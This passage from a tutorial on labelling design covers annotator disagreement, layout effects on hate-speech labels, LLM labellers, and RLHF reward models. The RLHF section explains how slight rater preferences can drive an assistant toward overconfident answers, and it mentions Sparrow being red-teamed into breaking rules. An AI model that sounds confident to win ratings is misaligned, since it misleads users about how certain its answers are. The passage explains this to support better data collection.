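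Requesters who must enforce a policy should use a single standard, and those who want to learn how people react should record many views. For many datasets, the requester instead asks for opinions, takes a majority vote and treats the result as the truth, so the labels neither follow a stated rule nor show what people think. The same choice comes up when people compare a chatbot's answers, since they often want different things from a reply.

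### Training on a split vote

A requester who keeps the individual labels can train on them directly. Suppose three labellers call a message a threat, two call it harmless, and the model gives a probability *q* that it is a threat. The usual training penalty, or *loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. With a majority vote the label is "threat", so

loss = −ln *q*.

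This is smallest when *q* = 1, and the two dissenting votes have no effect. To train on the *distribution* of labels, the requester weights each answer by its share of the votes:

loss = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *q* = 0.6.

| Model's prediction | Loss with majority label | Loss with 3-to-2 distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

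Training on the majority label rewards the model for becoming certain about a message that divided the labellers, whereas training on the distribution of their answers penalises that certainty. In logistic regression, each weight update is proportional to the target minus the prediction. If 60% of the labellers chose the majority label, the distribution sets the target at 0.6 instead of 1, so a prediction of 0.3 rises less than half as fast, and a prediction of 0.9 falls instead of rising.

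However, a 3-to-2 split is a rough estimate. If the requester could ask everyone, the share of "yes" answers might be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The model has to average out this error over many similar messages. Some answers are also mistakes, so a score of 0.8 for an obvious threat may reflect misclicks rather than sincere doubts.

The other option is to predict each labeller separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models in which all labellers share most of the network, the part that processes the text, and each labeller has an output of her own. If the first three labellers said "threat" and the last two said "harmless", the average loss over their five outputs is

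loss = −⅕ [ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + ln *q*₃ + ln(1 − *q*₄) + ln(1 − *q*₅)].

If the model gave the same prediction for everyone, this would equal the distribution loss, which can't fall below 0.67. With separate predictions it can fall to 0 if the model learns how each labeller tends to answer. The sum leaves out labellers who did not see the message. Once trained, the model can predict how every labeller would have answered, and the requester can take a vote over the predictions or look at how they divide.

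On seven tasks, this did as well as or better than training on merged labels, even when the aim was to predict the majority label. The spread of the predictions was also a better guide to where people disagree than traditional measures of a model's uncertainty. A moderation system could use the spread to pass divisive messages to a person instead of deciding by itself.

The method needs a fair number of labels from each person and produces many outputs when the crowd is large. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) therefore groups labellers who tend to agree and makes one prediction per group. It reports better results than either a majority vote or a separate model for each labeller, with less computation than the separate models.

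### How well models predict individual labellers

Learning With Disagreements is a series of competitions in which teams train models on unmerged labels. *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, the second in the series, covered only subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. Its organisers called merged labels "obviously inappropriate" for these tasks, but that is too strong, since a company with a policy on offensive language has good reason to want one label per post.

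Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third competition, which had four datasets. Fifteen teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item, and 11 of them also predicted what each person would answer. The table shows the errors in predicting individual answers.

| Dataset | Labellers | Best system | Always giving the commonest answer |
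|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies, nine languages | 506 | 28.9% wrong | 31.6% wrong |
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | 872 | off by 16% of the scale | off by 24% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated from −5 to 5 | 4 | off by 8% of the scale | off by 36% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 4 | 12.4% wrong | 34.5% wrong |

For irony, the best system was barely better at predicting individual labellers' answers than one that gives the same answer every time, even with details of the labellers' age, ethnicity and nationality and many of their earlier answers. Only the winning team beat that baseline significantly. Predicting the distribution of answers was somewhat easier. The best system's estimate of the share of people who would call a reply ironic was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

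The much better results in the last two rows come from datasets with only four labellers, who labelled every item and explained each label. The leading systems used the explanations as input, and it is much easier to predict a labeller's label for an item after reading their explanation of it. A new message that nobody has labelled will have no such explanation, so these scores may be a poor guide to how the models would perform in use.

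Leonardelli and colleagues also compared what the teams had learned about labellers' backgrounds. The overall winner was a large language model given examples of each person's earlier labels. The examples helped it a lot, but demographic details hardly helped. Nationality and ethnicity did help a smaller model. This makes sense if demographics are a rough substitute for a record of what someone thinks. The three best systems all predicted each person's labels first, then added up the predictions to get a distribution.

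Every labeller in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well such models predict the answers of new labellers. This matters to any project with high turnover.

### Asking labellers for their reasons

One pair of questions in the competition was "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" On the scale from −5 (different meaning) to 5 (same meaning), the four labellers answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, which isn't close to any of their answers. Perhaps two labellers judged whether the questions were about the same topic, and the other two judged whether they would have the same answer. If so, the instructions caused the disagreement, and a short explanation from each labeller would show this.

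Asking workers for reasons costs money and doesn't always improve the labels. Pradhan and colleagues review two earlier experiments. In one, by Drapeau and others in 2016, workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after reading an argument for the opposite answer. Accuracy rose, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further. In the other, by Chang, Amershi and Kamar in 2017, asking workers for justifications without using them did not make the crowd more accurate. Asking for excerpts of web pages did bring large gains, but an excerpt forces people to look at the item again, whereas they can write a justification such as "because it looks like a dog" without doing so.

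For matters of opinion, the reasons workers give may be more useful than any gain in accuracy from asking for them. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge how fair short texts were. The workers also marked the words that had influenced them, named the parts of their own background that seemed relevant, and explained the connection. The relevant parts changed from one text to the next, so a fixed profile of age and gender would have left out much of what mattered. Some workers admitted that they knew too little about the people concerned to judge, and some changed their minds while writing.

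The task took 32 minutes on average, so at £9 an hour each short labelling session cost £4.80 per person. It also asked people to reveal painful experiences to a stranger, and Arzberger and colleagues list this emotional exposure as a drawback. They interviewed five of the workers afterwards but did not train a model, so nobody knows yet whether labels with this kind of explanation lead to better model behaviour.

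The requester can save money by asking for reasons only when the votes are close, as Chang, Amershi and Kamar did when workers disagreed. Suppose five people label 10,000 messages, the votes on 1,000 of them split 3 to 2, and a one-sentence reason costs 20 cents. Asking everyone about every message would cost $10,000, while asking only about the messages with split votes would cost $1,000. The requester would still miss the veiled threats that all five read as harmless, so she should also ask for reasons on a random sample of the messages with unanimous votes.

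## What classifiers learn from the labelling design

Changing the labelling design can change the labels without much changing the model trained on them. With enough examples, training averages out random errors, but the model learns systematic errors as if they were correct. Measuring only the labels therefore doesn't show how much a design affects the model. Tsipras and colleagues' study of ImageNet's yes-or-no question didn't measure that effect either. A direct test requires labelling the same items with at least two designs and training the same kind of model on each set of labels.

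### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection for hate speech research, including many that earlier labellers had disagreed about. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, and each person judged up to 50 tweets. Everyone read the same examples and definitions. Hate speech was defined as expressing hatred towards a group or aiming to humiliate its members, and offensive language as highly offensive but falling short of hate speech. A tweet could contain both.

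The researchers assigned each labeller at random to one of five layouts. Some labellers saw both categories on one screen and ticked all that applied. Others answered on two screens per tweet, or went through all their tweets with one question and then again with the other. Each tweet got three sets of answers in every layout, or about 45,000 sets in all.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
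|---|---|---|
| One screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Two rounds, hate speech first | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Two rounds, offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The 6.7-point gap between the lowest and highest shares of hate speech is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report that the difference between 29.6% and 28.2% is almost six times its standard error. A simple calculation from the number of labels gives a ratio of only about two, and the ratio would normally be lower after accounting for each person supplying up to 50 labels.

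The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Its list put hate speech first, so some people may have ticked that and moved on without considering the second option. This would explain why there were fewer offensive-language labels, but not why there were also fewer hate-speech labels. Seeing the two categories together may also have made people exaggerate the difference between them. In the versions with two rounds, people used each label less often when it came second, possibly because they were tired. Kern and colleagues suggest all these explanations but could not tell which were right, and they regret not having included a single screen with the options in reverse order.

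An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers found a larger effect of order. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) also asked about hate speech and offensive language, but measured only the labels. According to the figures Kern and colleagues quote, labellers found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. They found offensive language in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and in 35.4% when it came second, which does not support Kern and colleagues' statement that the converse held for offensive language.

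In the earlier experiment, the single screen produced more offensive-language labels (40.0%) than either two-screen version, but in the later experiment it produced the fewest. A requester can expect the layout to affect the labels, but can't yet predict in which direction.

### Five models from five layouts

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They kept each tweet's three labels separate, so each tweet appeared three times in a training set, sometimes with conflicting labels. The table shows how well each model predicted the combined test labels from all five layouts, averaged over ten training runs.

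| Layout used for training | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech | ROC-AUC, offensive | ROC-AUC, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 77.2% | 69.0% | 0.846 | 0.806 |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 79.2% | 70.4% | 0.866 | 0.803 |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 80.2% | 68.1% | 0.862 | 0.800 |
| Two rounds, hate speech first | 79.7% | 70.1% | 0.857 | 0.801 |
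| Two rounds, offensive language first | 79.4% | 69.6% | 0.863 | 0.794 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels that the model predicts correctly. Guessing gives 50%, and so does always answering "no". *ROC-AUC* is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" a higher score than a randomly chosen "no". No model could reach 100% here, because people often gave the same tweet different labels.

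The differences are small, at most three points of balanced accuracy for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech. Averaging over ten runs removes most of the random variation from training, but not the variation from which people and tweets were sampled, and the table gives no error ranges. Kern and colleagues write that the single screen produced the worst models for offensive language and the best for hate speech. The claim about hate speech holds only for ROC-AUC, by 0.003, and on balanced accuracy the single screen came fourth out of five. They conclude that none of the layouts was clearly superior.

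None of the five models consistently did best on test labels from the layout it was trained on, which suggests that they hadn't learned the quirks of their own layouts. Performance depended more on the layout used to collect the test labels. For example, labels from the single screen were harder than average to predict for offensive language and the easiest for hate speech, whichever layout the model had trained on. A score on test labels collected with only one layout therefore partly reflects that layout.

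In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, classifiers better matched new labels collected in the format they were trained on. This may be because the two formats asked for different things, a connecting word or a question, whereas these five layouts shared their questions and definitions. It may also matter that a layout can make people more likely to say "yes" to everything. A model that learns this scores every tweet somewhat higher but ranks them in the same order, and ROC-AUC depends only on the order.

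The layouts had a clearer effect on which tweets the models flagged. Kern and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the majority labels from each pair of layouts, and then between the predictions of each pair of models.

| Pairs of layouts | Agreement between majority labels | Agreement between models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, single screen and another layout | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |
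| Offensive language, any two of the other layouts | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Hate speech, any two layouts | 0.48–0.60 | 0.75–0.84 |

The models agreed with one another much more than the people did, as one would expect if training averages out random disagreement. But for offensive language, the model trained on labels from the single screen still differed from the other four, which made nearly the same predictions as one another. The single-screen labels therefore probably contained a systematic difference that the model learned. This is the best evidence in the study that layout affects a model, although the study does not report how much two models differ when trained on separate sets of labels from the same layout.

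They also trained models on growing amounts of data, adding 1% at a time. The layouts made little difference to how fast the models learned to detect offensive language. For hate speech, models trained on labels from the layout with that question in the second round needed more data at first to reach an acceptable level. Each result comes from a single training run, so small dips and small differences between layouts mean little.

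Kern and colleagues do not report how many tweets each model would flag, which is what a company using the filter would notice first. A filter that exactly reproduced its labellers' habits would flag 3,350 of 10,000 similar tweets if it were trained on labels from the layout with the highest share of hate speech labels, and 2,680 if it were trained on labels from the single screen. Filters that are equally accurate by the measures in the table can still differ by hundreds of deleted posts.

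### Models that learn a worker's habits

A model can also learn the habits of individual workers, especially when they write the training examples themselves. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three such datasets. For MNLI, 380 workers wrote over 400,000 sentences that follow from a given sentence, contradict it or do neither. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, much smaller groups wrote multiple-choice questions. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

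If a worker tends to make the right answer longer than the wrong ones, a model that recognises her style can guess the answer without understanding the question. Geva and colleagues looked for this by training BERT in several ways.

Adding to each example the ID of the worker who wrote it raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Accuracy also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that could be chance. BERT was then trained to identify, from the text alone, which of the five most productive workers had written an example. It did this well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, and poorly on MNLI, with scores below 0.5.

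Finally, they tested BERT on examples from people whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five minor contributors in turn. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups than for random selections of the same size, though the individual figures are rough because each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

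Geva and colleagues tested whether the new workers had simply written harder questions. They held out one of the most productive workers at a time, then moved 10–30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the top workers on both sets of multiple-choice questions, whereas the added examples should have helped little if the questions were merely hard. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and spreads the work more evenly.

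The threat filter would be less exposed to this problem, because people who only click "yes" or "no" on messages that others wrote leave no style to recognise. It could still learn one person's standard if she supplied a large share of the labels. OpenAI's reward model, which learned from people's choices between given answers, lost only about three points on labellers it had not seen. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people produce the training and test sets. In a random split, both sets contain the same labellers' habits, so the test score includes whatever the model gained by learning them.

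### Clues that workers leave in what they write

Workers who follow the same instructions can also develop the same habits, and a test set from new workers would then show them too. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found such habits in MNLI and in SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. Workers were given a sentence and had to write one sentence that is definitely true, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. A model trained on these pairs has to read both sentences and name the relation between them.

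The researchers trained a simple text classifier that saw only the worker's sentence. Without the first sentence, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common category, which would be right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. The classifier was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI.

Workers had taken shortcuts that revealed the category. They often wrote false sentences by using "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote sentences that might be true by adding a reason or purpose. They made true sentences by replacing specific words with general ones or by deleting words. Nearly 9% of the true sentences in SNLI used only words from the original, compared with 0.2% of the others.

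Some shortcuts may have come from the requester's own examples. The instructions for SNLI gave the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field." The example of a true sentence to go with it was "There are animals outdoors", and the example of one that might be true said that some puppies were running to catch a stick. In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of true sentences, and purposes like catching a stick are typical of sentences that might be true.

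Gururangan and colleagues tested whether better models relied on the same clues. They retrained three leading systems of the time and scored them separately on the test items the simple classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. On SNLI, the systems got 92–93% of the first group right but only 69–73% of the second. Part of this gap may exist because some items are hard for any program. The systems still did much better than guessing on the second group, so they had learned something about how the sentences relate.

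The usual checks on labellers would not have caught this, because the labels are correct. "Nobody is outside" does contradict a sentence about dogs in a field. The fault is in the selection of examples, and deleting the easy ones doesn't fix it. If a requester removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears only in the other two categories and becomes a clue for those.

### What a few examples in the instructions do

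Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied how instructions influenced what workers wrote for 14 datasets, most of them collections of questions. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples in the instructions shared one word pattern, and workers followed it in about 60% of the items they then wrote. For Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell who or what a text refers to, about a third of the examples asked for someone's or something's name, as did more than half of the finished questions.

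Some tasks invite a certain kind of question, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that the examples caused the pattern. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples. The share of questions about duration that began "How long" rose from 38% without examples to 68% with them. For Quoref, the share of questions asking for a name rose from 8% to 32%. With only ten writers, these percentages are imprecise, but the experiment supports the claim that examples narrow what people write.

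The researchers also trained models on seven of the datasets, using either only the training questions that followed the pattern or the full training set. The table shows how many points higher each model's F1 score was on test questions with the pattern than on those without it. The averages cover the six datasets that every model was trained on.

| Model | Trained only on questions with the pattern | Trained on all questions |
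|---|---|---|
| T5, base size | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| T5, large | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| BART, base size | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| BART, large | 10.8 | 4.9 |

Parmar and colleagues conclude that large models are generally less sensitive to such patterns. This is true of T5, but when BART was trained on all questions, the larger version had just as big a gap as the smaller one. For models trained only on questions with the pattern, the paper's averages exaggerate the difference between the two sizes, because they include the seventh dataset only for the smaller size.

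The seventh dataset, DROP, tests reasoning with numbers, and many of its questions ask how many yards or touchdowns there were in a football game. A specialised model trained only on questions with this pattern scored 75.7 on similar test questions and 31.8 on the rest. After training on the full set, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The other questions were therefore no harder, and the first version did poorly on them because it had not seen enough variety. Parmar and colleagues suggest that requesters increase variety by showing each writer a different small random sample from a large pool of examples.

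### What labellers know about the writer

Labellers who see only the text of a message may misjudge it because they don't know who wrote it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied this problem in tweets written in African American English. Some words that are rude elsewhere are ordinary among speakers of that dialect. They used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, then trained classifiers on two large collections that crowd workers had labelled. Kern and colleagues later took their tweets from one of these collections.

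The classifier trained on that collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that labellers had not marked as offensive, compared with 9.0% for tweets in English typical of white Americans. The other collection produced a similar gap for "abusive" tweets (26.0% and 4.5%). Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. It flagged tweets as offensive about one and a half times as often when the author was African American.

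Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The first classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). This is possible only if at least 87% of the tweets in African American English were labelled "offensive", so a classifier could match the labellers nearly every time by calling almost all of those tweets offensive.

The labellers may not be the only source of the bias. The collection's creators found its tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech list. If speakers of African American English use some of those terms harmlessly, the search would have brought in an unusual selection of their tweets. Over three quarters of the tweets in the collection are labelled "offensive".

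To test whether the labelling design could reduce the bias, Sap and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers relabel 1,351 of the tweets. One group saw only the text. A second also saw the estimated dialect and was told that it could hint at the author's race. A third was asked directly to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

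| What labellers saw | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. But the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. The extra information may have helped people understand the tweets, or it may have led them to give milder answers because they did not want to seem prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were white, so the study doesn't show how speakers of the dialect would have judged the same tweets. Sap and colleagues trained their classifiers only on the old labels, so it is still unknown how much fairer a classifier trained on the new ones would be.

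### When the labeller is a language model

All the models in these experiments are small by current standards. The large version of T5 has 770 million weights, while Llama 3.1 70B, a language model released in 2024, has about 70 billion. Requesters increasingly ask such large models to do the labelling, and the layout then becomes part of the prompt.

In September 2026, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested whether design matters there too. They gave Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets to seven language models, using the same two categories and 12 designs. The designs combined three choices:

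- the prompt asked about the two categories separately, together with offensive language first, or together with hate speech first;
- the model received one tweet at a time or six;
- it gave only its labels, or also stated its confidence in each.

Every model labelled every tweet three times with each design. With the same model and design, median agreement between the three runs was 0.91. When the design changed, the median for the same model was 0.76. The first figure is Fleiss' kappa and the second is Cohen's kappa, so the difference between them is approximate. For the second comparison, the researchers first merged each design's three runs by majority vote, which removes some random variation, so the figures probably understate how much disagreement a change of design adds. The table gives averages for each model.

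| Model | Same design, repeated | Different designs | Compared with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Llama 4 almost always gave the same labels when rerun on the same prompt, but its labels changed with the labelling design about as much as those of less consistent models. Rerunning the prompt would not have revealed this sensitivity to the design.

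Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range comes from the choice of model, but the design also affected the labels. Sending six tweets at once lowered the share of offensive-language labels by 5.9 points on average, with a drop of 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B and almost no change for GPT-5.4. For hate speech, the same change raised the share in three models and lowered it in four, so a requester can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

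Reiter and colleagues express the total uncertainty as a *design effect*, the full variance of an estimated share divided by the variance from sampling tweets alone. It was 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. If someone picked one of these models and designs at random and labelled 3,000 tweets, their estimate of the offensive share would be about as precise as one from 3,000 / 76.7 ≈ 39 tweets with sampling as the only source of error.

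Human labellers' answers varied less across designs than language models' did. Across Kern and colleagues' five layouts, the share of offensive-language labels from people had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the share of hate-speech labels 2.7. For language models, the figures were 4.6 and 5.1 across the six designs that did not ask for confidence. Part of the difference arises because the models faced a harder set of changes, which included labelling six tweets at once. People never had to do that.

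Tests on people may also mislead a requester who plans to use a model. Asking both questions together lowered the share of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points among people. Reiter and colleagues contrast this with a rise of 2.7 points among language models, but the models' prompt listed offensive language first, while the screen shown to people listed hate speech first. When the prompt also listed hate speech first, the rise was only 1.1 points, and the share fell for two of the seven models, as it had for people.

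The researchers also warn against relying on a model's stated confidence to find unstable labels, because confidence dropped when the same tweets came in groups of six, and asking for it changed some of the labels. Their detailed results are more encouraging. When a tweet whose GPT-5.4 label changed between designs was paired with one whose label did not, GPT-5.4 had on average stated lower confidence for the first in about 93% of pairs. The figure was around 70% for the weakest models. Low confidence could therefore help a requester choose which tweets to show to a person, although high confidence is little evidence that a label is right.

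Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on these labels, so the study did not measure how much of the variation a classifier would learn. A classifier might learn a language model's quirks more readily than a crowd's. Changing the layout shifts people's labels, but those labels already contain plenty of random disagreement, whereas most of these models made the same choice almost every time. A requester who labels 100,000 messages with one prompt gives the classifier very consistent examples, including of any mistakes that prompt causes.

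## What chat assistants learn from human ratings

A classifier applies the habits it learned from its labellers to messages that other people wrote, whereas developers train a chat assistant to write text that raters score highly. If raters trust a confident tone a little too much, the assistant may sound confident far more often than the answers they originally rated did.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained assistant

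Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They can't judge the huge number of answers that an assistant writes during training, so the developer first trains a reward model on their choices, as OpenAI did for its book summariser and for InstructGPT. This model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

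P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Suppose a user asks whether eggs are safe to eat two weeks after the date on the box. Answer A is "probably", with an explanation of how to check, and answer B is just "yes". The reward model gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.6, so the formula gives a 40% probability that a rater will choose A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.91, and training reduces it by raising A's reward and lowering B's in proportion to the prediction error of 0.60. If the rewards could move freely and the step size were 0.5, A's reward would rise to 0.50, B's would fall to 0.30, and the predicted probability would become 55%.

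The next stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, because otherwise the assistant may drift into strange text that happens to score well. It then learns to maximise the average of

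*r* − *β* ln(*P* / *P*₀),

where *P* is the probability that the assistant now gives to its answer, *P*₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

This stage can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose the original model writes confident and cautious answers equally often, and the two kinds are otherwise equally good. If 55% of raters prefer the confident answer, the reward model scores it ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher. At the maximum of the formula above, the ratio of confident to cautious answers is e<sup>0.20/*β*</sup>. The table shows the resulting share of confident answers.

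| Raters who prefer the confident answer | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.2 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A classifier trained on the same votes would predict 55% for the confident version. The assistant learns to choose that version more than 55% of the time because it gets a slightly higher reward each time it does.

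Only shared preferences grow like this. If half the raters prefer confident answers and the other half prefer cautious ones equally strongly, both kinds of answer earn the same reward. But raters share many preferences, since InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of new labellers almost as well as those of the labellers it had learned from.

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and training usually stops before it reaches the maximum, so the percentages only show the direction of the effect. But a trained assistant can write answers more confident than any the raters compared, and the reward model has no examples of how people would judge those.

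### Single scores or comparisons

Most developers collect comparisons because they expect people to choose between two answers more reliably than they can score one. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this on 720 prompts, each with two answers, from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The 33 raters were computer science students with an hour's training. They scored each answer from 1 to 5. At another time, they chose between the same two answers and rated how much better their choice was. Two people judged every item in both formats.

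| | Single scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for the scores, or for the size of the preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Both raters favour the same answer, or neither has a preference | 54% | 59% |
| Kappa for which answer is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The kappas count near misses as partial agreement. Neither format was clearly more reliable. Single scores also show the requester whether both answers were bad, which a choice between them doesn't.

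Raters favoured the same answer in both formats only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. That is possible, but some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because nobody judged the same items twice in the same format. On the full dataset, the kappa between the same person's preferences in the two formats was 0.50, higher than the kappa between two people using the same format. The paper describes agreement across formats as weaker than agreement within one, but this is true only after the items with the largest disagreements are removed.

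The items that raters strongly disagreed on were mostly different in the two formats. When a requester deletes "ambiguous" items before training, some of the deleted items are therefore ones that were awkward to judge in the format used.

### One rule at a time

When raters only choose the better answer, developers can't tell what was wrong with the other one. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) split the judgement into 23 rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built to answer factual questions. The rules included not making threats and not offering financial advice. A rater received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, then said whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies, some of which were shown with quotations from the web.

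To test whether specific rules help, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, people tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, and in the others they tried to make it say anything harmful. Two new raters per rule then judged each conversation against every specific rule and against a general rule about harm. Raters agreed more on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule (alpha 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) than on whether it had broken the general rule (alpha 0.37, 0.29 to 0.46).

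Including the text of a specific rule in the classifier's input also seemed to help. A classifier that took the conversation and the text of one rule as input reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85 at detecting whether any rule had been broken, while one that took only the conversation reached 0.77. Both were trained on the same answers about specific rules, so the gain comes from the classifier's design, not from better human judgements. No classifier in the comparison was trained on answers to the general question.

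The general question was still useful for finding gaps in the rules. At least 19 of the conversations in which people looked for any kind of harm contained a harm that no specific rule covered.

For the final training, Glaese and colleagues added a score for following the rules to a score for being the preferred reply. When they trained Sparrow only on preferences, people liked its replies much more, but it broke more rules. Many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked on the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. When Sparrow was trained on both scores and showed users the best of eight candidate replies, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

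Sparrow did not get better at following its rules on insults, stereotypes, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. In tests of social bias, training made some stereotyped patterns worse, for example in guesses about who a pronoun refers to. A rater who judges one conversation at a time can't see a pattern that appears only across hundreds of them.

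### Marking the faulty passage

Raters can also show where an answer goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers read answers of a few sentences, along with the source passages. Workers marked words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and claims that were false or unsupported by the passages. They also noted missing information. The same group of workers separately compared pairs of answers, which is the usual method. Each task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question.

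The researchers trained one reward model for each type of error. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, the factual model gave +1 or −1 to each whole sentence, and the completeness model scored the full answer. They then trained one copy of T5, a small language model, with these three rewards and another with a single reward based on the comparisons.

People judged 200 answers from each version. The version trained on marked passages was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and it made fewer factual errors. Raters preferred it overall in 30.5% of cases and the other version in 24.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The reward model for overall preferences predicted only 57.2% of new choices correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The reward model for completeness got 70.9% of its comparisons right.

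This test changed several things at once, including the question, the number of reward models and the length of text each reward covered. Another experiment, on toxic language, used the same automatic scorer throughout. Scoring every sentence reduced the average toxicity of the worst of four outputs to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for scoring only the finished text. Feedback that shows where the problem is therefore seems to help, though this comparison involved no human raters.

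### Marking each step of a solution

A solution to a mathematics problem divides naturally into steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first negative one. A neutral step was correct but made no progress. Labellers knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution. Before doing most of the labelling, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

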